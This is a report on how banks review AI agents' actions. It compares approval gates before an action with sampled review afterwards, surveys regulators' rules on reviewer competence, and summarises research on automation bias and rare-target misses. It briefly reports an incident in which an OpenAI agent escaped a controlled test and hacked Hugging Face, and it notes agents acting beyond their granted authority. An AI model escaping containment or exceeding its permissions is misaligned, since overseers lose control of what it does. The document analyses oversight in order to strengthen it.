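# Human approval and sampled review of AI actions in banking, and what makes a reviewer competent

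## Two choices: review before or after the action, and review of all or some

Human review of AI actions in banking means that bank staff check what an AI system does on the bank's behalf, such as sending messages to customers, refunding fees, releasing payments and restricting accounts. Banks have long checked their clerks' work, and much of that practice carries over. But an AI system can take more actions in a day than a whole department could read in a week, so the bank has to decide which actions a person will review, and when.

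### What an AI agent does in a bank

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can act on other systems. Suppose a customer writes that the bank charged him a late-payment fee although he paid on time. The agent reads the message, looks up the account, finds the payment date and compares it with the bank's fee policy. If the policy entitles him to a refund, the agent sends the bank's ledger an instruction to credit him £25, then writes to tell him. Until it sends that instruction, the agent has only read information, so a mistake has not yet affected anyone. The credit and the letter are customer-facing actions, meaning actions that a customer sees or that change the customer's money, access or rights.

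Several banks put agents of this sort in front of customers in 2026. Customers of Starling Bank, a British app-based bank, can ask its assistant how to save £500 for a trip in July, and the assistant can set up the automatic transfers, according to Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026). The bank opened the tool to personal customers in March and to business customers in August, the latter announced in Starling Bank's *Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business* (2026). Backbase, a Dutch software company, sells agents that block and replace a lost card. The Paypers' *Backbase rolls out Conversational Banking* reports the company's own count of more than ten banks using the product live, including one in South Africa that has used it for 22 million customer interactions. Gradient Labs' *The Largest-Known AI Agent Deployment In Banking*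 (2026) describes an agent that answers support questions for a European digital bank with around 10 million users. Software, rather than a person, checks every one of those conversations before and after the agent responds, for example for financial advice or an unflagged complaint.

Most of this is work the customer has asked for. Backbase's agents also need the customer's explicit confirmation before a consequential step. This is a useful check on whether the agent understood the request, but not on whether the request was wise, since a scam victim will usually confirm the payment. It is much harder to find public accounts of agents that act on the bank's own authority, by releasing a payment that a fraud filter has stopped or by restricting an account. Banks are even more wary of agents they do not run themselves. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports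 that large American banks let customers' outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, gives the fullest figure for how common agents are in finance. The centre surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 52% were at least piloting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. The share was 57% among fintechs and 45% among traditional institutions, which include insurers and asset managers as well as banks. Firms volunteered for the survey and reported on themselves, and the centre warns that those keenest on AI may have been more likely to respond, so 45% is probably too high for that period. The figure is also months old, and adoption is rising.

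A firm with a single small pilot counts towards the 52%, which helps to reconcile the figure with Bhavi Mehta's view that AI was still experimental at most financial firms. Mehta, a partner at the consultancy Bain, told Insurance Journal in *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* that these firms had rolled it out "in very narrow areas".

### Two decisions that one label hides

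An approval gate is a point where an AI action waits until a person approves or rejects it. In the refund example, the gate sits just before the instruction to the ledger. The agent prepares the credit and the case joins a queue. The customer gets no refund until a member of staff opens the case, checks the payment date and the policy, and approves the credit.

Sampled review means checking a selection of the AI's actions, usually after they have taken effect. The agent credits the £25 at once, and the next morning a reviewer checks perhaps 20 of the previous day's 1,000 refunds. If one is wrong, the bank can try to take the money back, but it is often more useful to correct the agent's instructions and search for other refunds with the same fault.

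People in the industry tend to describe this choice as one between a "human-in-the-loop" and a "human-on-the-loop". The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, defined both terms in its June 2026 consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The first means "human approval of all decisions made by AI", and the second means human intervention periodically or only where necessary. The first therefore requires review of every decision before the action, while the second does not require review of every decision or specify whether it happens before or after the action.

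The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's glossary instead distinguishes a system with a human in the loop, which acts only with human approval, from a system with a human on the loop, which acts by itself while a human can intervene. Neither term specifies how many actions a person reviews, so a bank that writes "human-in-the-loop" into its policy has not yet told its staff how many to review.

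The Financial Stability Board's list of controls for agents includes human approval, or approval by two people, for transactions above a certain value. This control fits neither of the board's own labels because it comes before the action and covers only some actions. (The board's final guidance of October 2026 asks firms for clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.) It is simpler to drop the labels and ask whether review happens before or after the action and whether it covers all actions or some, which gives four combinations.

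| | Review of all actions | Review of some actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the action takes effect** | A person approves every release of a payment that the fraud filter has stopped | The system picks one fee refund in fifty at random and holds it until a person has looked at it |
| **After the action has taken effect** | The agent restricts an account at once, and a person checks every restriction within the hour | A reviewer reads 200 of the previous day's 20,000 replies to customers |

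The approval gate (top left) and the sample (bottom right) are familiar. The other two cells get too little attention.

In a random hold, the agent finishes its work on all 1,000 refunds before the system draws the 20 that will wait for review, so the agent cannot treat those 20 differently. Over enough days, the share of wrong refunds among the held cases gives a fair estimate of the share among all refunds, and the wrong ones that the reviewer catches never reach a customer's account. However, a few customers wait only because their refunds were drawn at random, and 980 refunds a day go through without review. The bank could instead hold every refund above £100. That would catch the more expensive mistakes, but the bank would learn little about the refunds below that amount.

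Reviewing every action afterwards suits actions that are urgent and few. A thief who has a customer's password can empty the account in minutes, so a restriction that waits for review may come too late. If the agent restricts the account immediately and a person examines every case within the hour, an innocent customer loses access for at most an hour instead of a weekend. This works because staff can lift a mistaken restriction, although the customer may already have had a card declined at a hotel.

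That customer's trouble shows why few actions in a bank are perfectly reversible or perfectly irreversible. An action is irreversible if nobody can fully undo its harm once it has taken effect. A useful measure is the recovery share, the fraction of the loss from a wrong action that the bank can still recover when it finds the mistake afterwards. If a bank wrongly releases £4,000 and gets £1,000 back from the receiving bank, the recovery share is a quarter.

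Timing determines how much harm a mistake does once a reviewer has caught it. If the action was held for approval, the mistake causes only a delay, but if it had already gone through, the bank loses whatever it can't recover. Coverage determines how many mistakes reach a reviewer and how much staff time the review takes. Holding a random tenth of payments for approval will stop about a tenth of the wrong ones at best. Reviewing every payment the next day could find nearly all of the wrong ones, but too late to recover most of the money.

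### The older practices behind both

Maker-checker, also called the four-eyes principle, is a banking rule that predates AI. It requires one person to prepare a transaction and another to approve it. The maker keys in the payee, the account and the amount. The system holds the entry until the checker, using a separate login, compares it with the customer's instruction and either releases it or sends it back. The second person catches mistakes, and a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. Before computers, banks were already splitting the keys or combination of a vault between two employees for the same reasons.

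The collapse of Barings, a British merchant bank, in February 1995 is still the standard example of what happens without such a separation. Nick Leeson ran the bank's futures trading in Singapore and also the back office that settled and recorded the trades. Because he controlled both, he was able to hide losses of more than £800 million.

Dual authorisation of payments is similar to maker-checker, and people often use the two names interchangeably. Strictly, the maker and the checker have different roles, whereas dual authorisation requires two authorised people to approve the same payment, as on a company cheque that needs two signatures. Banks and their business customers commonly use it only for payments above a set amount, so it belongs in the top right cell of the table, where some actions are reviewed before they happen. They were using it this way decades before anyone proposed it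 for AI agents.

Banks review telephone calls afterwards, because nobody can approve a conversation before it takes place. They record calls, and a quality analyst listens to a handful for each employee and scores them against a list, such as whether the employee verified the caller's identity, quoted the right fee and recognised a complaint. Gradient Labs now reports a quality assurance score for its AI agent too, at 98%, which is above that of the bank's human staff, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. A reviewer can also check written replies before they are sent, because they can wait a few minutes.

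Audit sampling provides statistical methods for reviewing only some actions. An auditor who cannot trace every entry in a ledger selects a sample, checks each item against its supporting documents, and uses the errors to estimate how far the whole ledger is likely to be wrong. Some methods give every entry the same chance of selection, and others give larger sums a larger chance. The auditor mainly wants to judge the ledger as a whole, with correcting individual entries secondary, while a checker in a payments team wants to stop a particular faulty payment, regardless of what it implies about the others.

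A human maker prepares transactions at roughly the speed at which a human checker can read them. An agent in the maker's place works faster than that, and experiments suggest that people check less well when the machine is nearly always right. So a bank needs to do more than assign a person to check each agent.

### An invented bank

The worked examples from here on use a single invented bank with invented figures. Its agent has wider powers than the public deployments described above. It answers customers, refunds fees, releases instant payments that the fraud filter has stopped, and restricts accounts that look compromised.

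| Action | Number a day | Share wrong | Average loss per wrong action | Wrong actions a day | Loss a day with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reply | 20,000 | 0.5% | £40 | 100 | £4,000 |
| Fee refund | 1,000 | 1% | £25 | 10 | £250 |
| Instant payment released | 200 | 0.5% | £4,000 | 1 | £4,000 |
| Account restricted | 20 | 2% | £1,500 | 0.4 | £600 |

The first four columns of the table are assumptions about the bank and its agent, and the last two are calculated from them by multiplication. An action counts as wrong if a competent member of staff with the full file would not have taken it. Examples are a reply that misstates an overdraft charge and the release of a payment to a fraudster. The figures cover only what the agent does, so they exclude genuine payments that it wrongly leaves on hold, even though the customer would count those as mistakes.

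Every review takes 5 minutes and costs £3. This is a simplification, since a refund takes less reading than a suspected fraud. A fresh reviewer has a detection rate of 80%, meaning they catch 80% of the wrong actions they review. Reviewers can also reject a correct action. Such a false stop delays the customer and loses the bank some goodwill.

The bank's agent takes 21,220 actions a day, of which about 111 are wrong, and without review the bank loses £8,850 a day. Reviewing every action would take 1,768 hours a day, or 221 people reading without a break through an eight-hour shift. It would cost £63,660, about seven times the loss, and nearly all of that would go on reading replies. The 220 payments and restrictions make up about 1% of the actions but just over half of the loss, and reviewing all of them would take a little over 18 hours of staff time and cost £660. At a detection rate of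 80%, a wrong payment would still get past the reviewer about once every five days.

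## What regulators require of human review

The invented bank could have a person review every payment release and account restriction for £660 a day. Whether it must do so depends on the country and on how the action affects the customer. Few rules require a bank to have a person approve an AI action before it takes effect. More rules describe the reviewer, usually in terms of competence and authority, but they leave the bank to work out what those words mean for a given job.

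### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board gives the most detailed advice on AI agents in finance, though its publications are not binding. Its June 2026 draft sets out 12 practices, and Sound Practice 10 covers human oversight. The board wants oversight to match the materiality and risk of each use of AI, as well as the system's autonomy, its complexity and how well its outputs can be explained. The board also says that for oversight to be more than a formality, the people doing it need "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene".

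A reviewer can fail any part of this test while passing the rest. Someone who sees the agent's recommendation to release a payment, but not the customer's payment history, lacks the ability to judge it. If they can see the history but need a manager's permission to reject the release, they lack authority. A reviewer whose bonus depends on clearing 100 cases a day may have both the ability and the authority, but also an incentive not to use them. The board suggests performance measures that reward the quality of a reviewer's decisions, and it wants firms to assess whether their reviewers are effective.

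Besides in-the-loop and on-the-loop oversight, the draft lists four other forms. Under "AI-in-the-loop", software monitors for problems and people respond to its alerts. A "human-in-command" decides how much the system may do alone and sets its limits. A "kill switch" lets staff stop the system or hand its work back to people in stages. "Contestability" gives customers a way to appeal. None of these requires a person to approve each action, but a bank that relies on samples needs at least the kill switch. If the morning's sample shows that the agent has misread the refund policy, the agent will keep making the same mistake, on up to 1,000 refunds a day, until someone stops it.

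For agents that handle customers' money, the draft combines human approval above a certain value with two other controls. Firms can deny the agent direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment, and they can keep an audit trail of what the agent did. Combining these controls is sensible because a £1,000 approval threshold alone would miss ten payments of £900 to the same fraudster. The board also suggests requiring approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the agent's original scope, whatever the sum.

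The draft provides for sampling through spot-checks, in which people periodically review a generative system's output to confirm that it has not become less consistent or stable over time. The board gives no sample size. For agents, it adds that monitoring may have to cover specific actions and their consequences as well as outputs. In the refund example, a reviewer would then check the ledger as well as the letter sent with the credit.

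The draft also recommends that firms investigate cases where reviewers consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, which the board calls rubber-stamping, or override the agent so often that something must be wrong with it. A high approval rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove rubber-stamping. With 0.5% of payment releases wrong, a perfect reviewer at the invented bank would approve about 199 of each day's 200. If errors are independent, there is a 37% chance that a day contains no wrong releases, in which case a perfect reviewer and a rubber-stamper would produce identical records.

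The board recommends that the staff who monitor an AI system after it goes live not be the people who designed it, and that the firm document who is responsible at each stage. Where an outside supplier discloses too little about its system, the board suggests heavier oversight, at least temporarily, including stricter approval for certain actions.

The board published its final text on 15 October 2026 and strengthened the part on agents. It asks for risk-based triggers and now also calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, CNA reported. A trigger is a condition, written in advance, that sends an action to a person, such as "any release above £2,000 to a payee the customer has never paid before". "High-risk payments" is too vague to be a trigger because staff and software could interpret it differently. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για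 τους AI agents* (2026) likewise describes the triggers as specific conditions that each firm sets based on the risks of its own application.

The board also withdrew its June draft's suggestion that banks adapt human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text instead warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. This matters for review because a manager checks all of a new clerk's work for a few months, then checks less, assuming that someone who handles ordinary cases well will at least ask about a strange one. Banks cannot safely assume this of an agent. Agents' behaviour can also change after this period, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts", according to the final text as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Three months without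 errors under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave under another.

None of this creates a legal duty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes the final report as a toolkit that firms can tailor and that the board will update. But in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expected the June draft to influence supervisors, and a bank would struggle to explain to its supervisor why it had no triggers. A bank should check the draft's finer points, such as the value threshold and the spot-checks, against the final wording before basing a policy on them.

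### The EU AI Act and its high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act binds banks, but its rules on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. The entry that matters most to a retail bank covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish a credit score, and it explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The annex also lists systems that price life and health insurance, recruit staff, or monitor staff performance.

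None of the invented bank's four actions looks high-risk under this list. The list does not include answering questions or refunding fees, and the bank releases payments and restricts accounts because of suspected fraud. That would change if the agent began assessing overdraft applications, even in the same chat window. A bank therefore has to classify each use separately.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and watch for anomalies. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The design must help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but the article does not specify how.

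Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer, and one that builds its own will usually be both provider and deployer. The requirement is the clearest statement on reviewers in any of the laws discussed here. Support matters because even a competent reviewer will soon start to review poorly with 400 cases in the queue and nobody to ask. But the Act does not set an examination, a minimum number of training hours or a share of errors that an overseer must catch.

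Neither article requires a person to approve each credit decision. The overseer must be able to intervene, which is compatible with reviewing only some of the decisions. For certain remote biometric identification systems, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but the drafters wrote no such rule for credit.

The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

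### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already applies, and it covers more of a bank's work than the AI Act does because it isn't limited to a list of uses. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a bank relies on the contract or consent exception, the customer can still obtain human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision.

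A wrongly refused £25 refund is unlikely to count as significant, but an account restriction could well do so, particularly if it lasts long enough for the customer to miss a rent payment. Under the regulation's recitals, a law may authorise automated decisions to prevent fraud, but the bank then has to identify the law it relies on.

In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines on when human involvement takes a decision out of the "solely automated" category. Human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and it must come from "someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision". A clerk who presses "confirm" on every restriction does not meet that description, so the bank's decisions still count as solely automated in law.

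The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that only the bank had made a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the duty to explain the score would fall only on the bank, which did not have the information to do so.

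The judgment concerned two separate firms and does not settle cases where an agent and its reviewer work for the same bank. But its reasoning could be used to challenge any approval gate where the reviewer sees little more than a risk score. If reviewers release nearly every payment the agent scores as safe and block nearly every one it scores as dangerous, a customer could argue that the score determined the outcome.

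Under Article 22, the timing of a review also matters legally. If the agent imposes a restriction at once and a person checks it within the hour, then on a plain reading that person took no part in the decision to impose it, and the bank needs one of the exceptions to cover the first hour. Sampled review helps even less. Each affected customer has the right to human intervention, so a bank cannot answer one customer's objection by showing that it reviewed 20 other people's cases.

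### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new law generally permits significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, though it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Under the safeguards, which resemble the European ones, the bank must tell the customer about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it.

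The 2025 Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". When applying this test, the bank must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can add detail through regulations. The phrase "in the taking of" supports the same reading as in the EU, that a person who looks at the case afterwards provides a safeguard but was not involved in the decision.

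The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, explains what makes human involvement meaningful in guidance on AI that it wrote under the earlier law. Reviewers should have the "authority and competence" to go against the system's recommendation. They should weigh the recommendation against all the available data and other factors, rather than apply it routinely. The regulator warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may legally count as solely automated.

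This makes the reviewer's record important. At the invented bank, a log of 200 approvals without notes would look the same whether or not the reviewer had read the files. Even a short reason for each decision would give the bank something to show a regulator, although a tired reviewer can paste the same reason into every entry.

### The United States and Singapore

American supervisors have said less about agents in banks. For years they dealt with algorithms mainly through guidance on "model risk", the risk of loss from a faulty or misused model. The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. It said such challenge depends on "incentives, competence, and influence", which nearly match the Financial Stability Board's incentive, ability and authority. But SR 11-7 dealt with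 people who test a model as a whole, such as the analysts who validate a credit score, rather than clerks who approve individual outputs.

The newer letter, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI, so American banks have no agreed standard for how many of an agent's actions a person should approve, or who that person should be. Banks are still responsible for an agent's mistakes, such as a wrong payment, because their general duty to operate safely and the consumer protection laws cover what the agent does.

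The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, warns in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human validation and approval, or exceed the authority the user meant to give them. Without creating new rules, it suggests that firms consider where to place a "human in the loop" and how to track and limit an agent's actions.

FINRA's older rules on communications are more useful to anyone designing a review, because they already separate messages that need approval before use from those that can be checked later. Under Rule 2210, a qualified principal must generally approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. A retail communication is written material that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Letters and emails to fewer people count as correspondence, which the firm must also supervise, but it can decide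 how much to review based on risk. The rules also limit who can approve, because a principal must be a supervisor who has registered with FINRA and normally passed an examination for the role.

Few replies from a bank's agent would come under these rules, since most concern deposit accounts and cards rather than securities, but the principle is still useful. A mistake in a template is repeated in every message that uses it, so it makes sense for a person to approve the template once and for reviewers to sample the individual replies. Passing an examination shows that a principal knew the rules at the time, but it doesn't guarantee that they will notice a wrong figure after reviewing dozens of messages.

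In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, put guidelines on AI risk management out for consultation. They would apply to all financial institutions in Singapore and cover generative AI and agents. A firm would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it, then apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion. Rating reliance separately is helpful because two banks can use the same agent to examine the same payments, but one may treat its output as a suggestion while the other lets it release the money. Firms would also be expected to have enough capable staff, and would have 12 months after the final version to adapt.

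Singapore's approach and the Financial Stability Board's both scale oversight to risk and leave the thresholds to the firm. They also have some common origins, as Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director at MAS, led the board's work on AI, according to the press release announcing its draft (FSB, 2026).

### What the industry disputes

Some firms doubt that human oversight can keep up with AI, though firms do not object to oversight in principle. At the Bank of England's roundtables on AI, firms said that agentic AI makes it harder to keep a human in the loop, and they asked for more testing and monitoring. An agent may take a dozen steps to settle one case, and a bank that had a person approve each step would lose most of the benefit of using the agent.

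How far the firms are right depends on the action. They are clearly right about the hypothetical bank's 20,000 daily replies, but a person can still approve each of its 200 payment releases without approving every database query that led to it. Testing and monitoring can't replace that approval, because neither stops a particular wrong payment from going out.

In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board had already conceded part of the firms' case. It accepted that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or automated, provided that the institution and its people remain accountable. It also suggested that firms define triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another as performance changes.

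The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a trade body for large banks and other capital markets firms, broadly agreed with the draft's account of benefits and risks. But GFMA (2026) argued for a "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral approach" and opposed turning the practices or their case studies into prescriptive rules. There is a good argument for this, since a £1,000 approval threshold might suit personal customers but would be absurd for a corporate treasury that pays its suppliers in millions. However, a bank can satisfy a broad principle on paper by describing a reviewer as competent without ever testing them.

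In its final text, the board lets firms set the thresholds, as GFMA would want, but presses them to state clearly when an agent must stop and ask. That seems reasonable, because an outsider can check whether a bank has followed its own trigger without knowing the right threshold for every business.

In its response, JPMorgan Chase says it wants firms to be able to distinguish an agent's actions from those of people and ordinary software, and it treats this as the foundation for other controls. Human approval and sampled review both depend on it. If the agent posts refunds under an employee's login, nobody can draw a fair sample of the agent's refunds from the ledger. Maker-checker can also fail, because the system might treat the employee whose login the agent used to prepare a payment as an independent person who can approve it.

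CNA links regulators' concern to a series of incidents, including one in July 2026 in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Requiring human approval would do little to stop an agent that can bypass it, which is a reason to restrict the agent's access to payment systems as well as review its requests.

The table compares the texts on the points a bank has to settle. None of the texts sets a detection rate that a reviewer must reach.

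| Rule or guidance | Approval before the action | Sampled review | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board, not binding | Recommended when a risk-based trigger applies; the firm sets the triggers | June draft recommends spot-checks of generated output, with no sample size | Ability, authority and incentive to intervene (June draft) |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, from December 2027 | Not required for each credit decision | Compatible, if overseers can still intervene | "Competence, training and authority", plus support |
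| GDPR, Article 22, for significant decisions | Needed to avoid a solely automated decision, unless an exception applies | Does not replace human intervention for the individual customer | Authority and competence to change the decision, under the 2018 guidelines |
| UK data protection law, for significant decisions | Not generally required if safeguards are in place | Does not replace human intervention for the individual customer | Authority and competence to go against the recommendation, under the regulator's guidance |
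| US letter SR 26-2 | No position on agents | No position on agents | No position on agents |
| FINRA's rules, for brokerage firms | Generally required for retail communications | Accepted for much correspondence, on the basis of risk | Registration as a principal, normally by examination |
| MAS proposal of November 2025 | Depends on the risk rating | Depends on the risk rating | Adequate capability, in general terms |

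## What experiments show about people who check machines

The invented bank assumes that a fresh reviewer catches 80% of the wrong actions they review. Psychologists have tested assumptions like this since the 1990s, first with students and pilots in flight simulations and more recently with doctors who get advice from AI. Their results vary widely, partly because people miss a machine's mistakes for several reasons.

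Automation complacency means checking a machine's work less closely because it is usually right. For example, a reviewer might stop opening the customer's payment history after 300 correct releases. Automation bias, which the EU AI Act mentions, can mean following the machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. A reviewer with this bias may open the history, see that the customer has never paid the payee before, and still approve the release because the agent rated it safe. People also miss things because those things are rare, even when no machine is involved. A remedy for one of these problems can leave the others unsolved.

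### Watching a machine that is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments with a PC flight simulation. Their 40 participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. Over four 30-minute sessions, the routine's reliability stayed constant (high or low) for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied.

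Some of the steady routines were consistently poor, so people may relax when a machine is predictable, not only when it is nearly perfect. A bank's agent that makes the same small share of mistakes every week would be predictable in this sense.

When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automated routine was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

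This is a reason for banks not to have staff approve payments between telephone calls. It is weaker evidence that a reviewer with no other duties will stay alert, because the participants worked for half an hour at a time and a shift lasts eight hours.

### Following advice against the evidence

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored its systems and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, describes an experiment of the same design. Eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map.

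Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong and said that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six other times.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (a detection rate of about 59%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (about 97%). Psychologists call these misses errors of omission. The students with the aid also made errors of commission, which means they followed the aid's instructions even though the instruments contradicted them. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

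The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Telling a bank's reviewers that the agent can be wrong may therefore not be enough, because these students had the same warning and still made errors.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. But they did better only when the aid was right, and did worse when it was wrong. That is a poor pattern for an approval gate, where the reviewer's job is to catch the agent's mistakes.

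Steering took up much of the students' attention, so the kind of complacency Parasuraman and colleagues studied may explain some of the missed events. It less convincingly explains why students followed wrong instructions, because the aid had drawn their attention to a particular gauge and they only had to look at it.

### Searching for something that is hardly ever there

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for targets in artificial baggage scans without advice from a machine. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the scans contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Psychologists now call this increase in misses as targets become rarer the low-prevalence effect.

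It matters a great deal whether people become less able to recognise a rare target or less willing to report one. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of targets that a person reports, and the false alarm rate F, the share of harmless cases that they wrongly report. At a bank, H is the detection rate and F is the rate of false stops. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

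sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well someone tells targets from harmless cases. The criterion measures how much evidence they want before reporting a target, so a higher value means they report less readily.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion (how much evidence people needed before reporting a target) rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) hardly changed. The shift was not reliably smaller among professionals, such as radiologists and security officers, than among novices. The true effect may be somewhat weaker, because the most extreme results came from small studies and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had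 usable data.

People also stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. A reviewer might close a payment file after the second screen when the suspicious detail is on the fourth. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many misses to hasty responses that people correct when given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 members of the public and attributed most misses to wandering attention. An undo button would help a reviewer who approved a payment too hastily, but not one who never noticed the problem.

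*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the best test in a real workplace. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. The radiologists had between 5 and 30 years of experience, and none reported recognising an inserted case. Even with the additions, only about 1% of the mammograms in their queue showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer.

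The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers they missed at work, seven were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was 20% at work and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

Putting these rates into the formulas gives a criterion of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 at work, so the radiologists were less ready to report a cancer at work. But their sensitivity also fell, from 1.79 to 1.37. If only the criterion had moved, false alarms should have dropped to about 10%. The calculation is rough because it pools different readers, but it suggests that something besides rarity, perhaps interruptions or fatigue, made the normal work harder.

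In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches that included much rarer targets. The searches came from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science reports the detection rates in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

| Experiment | How often the target appeared | Share of targets found |
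|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, artificial baggage scans | 50% of cases | 93% |
| | 10% | 84% |
| | 1% | 70% |
| Evans and colleagues, mammograms | 50%, in the laboratory | 88% |
| | About 1%, in normal work | 70% |
| Mitroff and Biggs, luggage game | Above 1%, for that kind of item | 92% |
| | Below 0.15%, for that kind of item | 27% |

The game's frequencies are for each kind of item, so a player could see illegal items fairly often and still overlook a particular rare one. A bank has the same problem. If one payment release in 200 is wrong, and the errors are split equally among five types of fraud, each type appears in one release in 1,000. If one type is more common than the others, reviewers may get good at spotting it and keep missing the rest.

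### Doctors with AI advice

Much of the recent evidence on professionals comes from medicine, because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

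Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct, but only 19.8% when they were wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Moderately experienced radiologists reached only 24.8% with wrong suggestions, so experience helped substantially only when radiologists had a lot of it. These figures can't be used to tell how the radiologists would have done without any suggestions.

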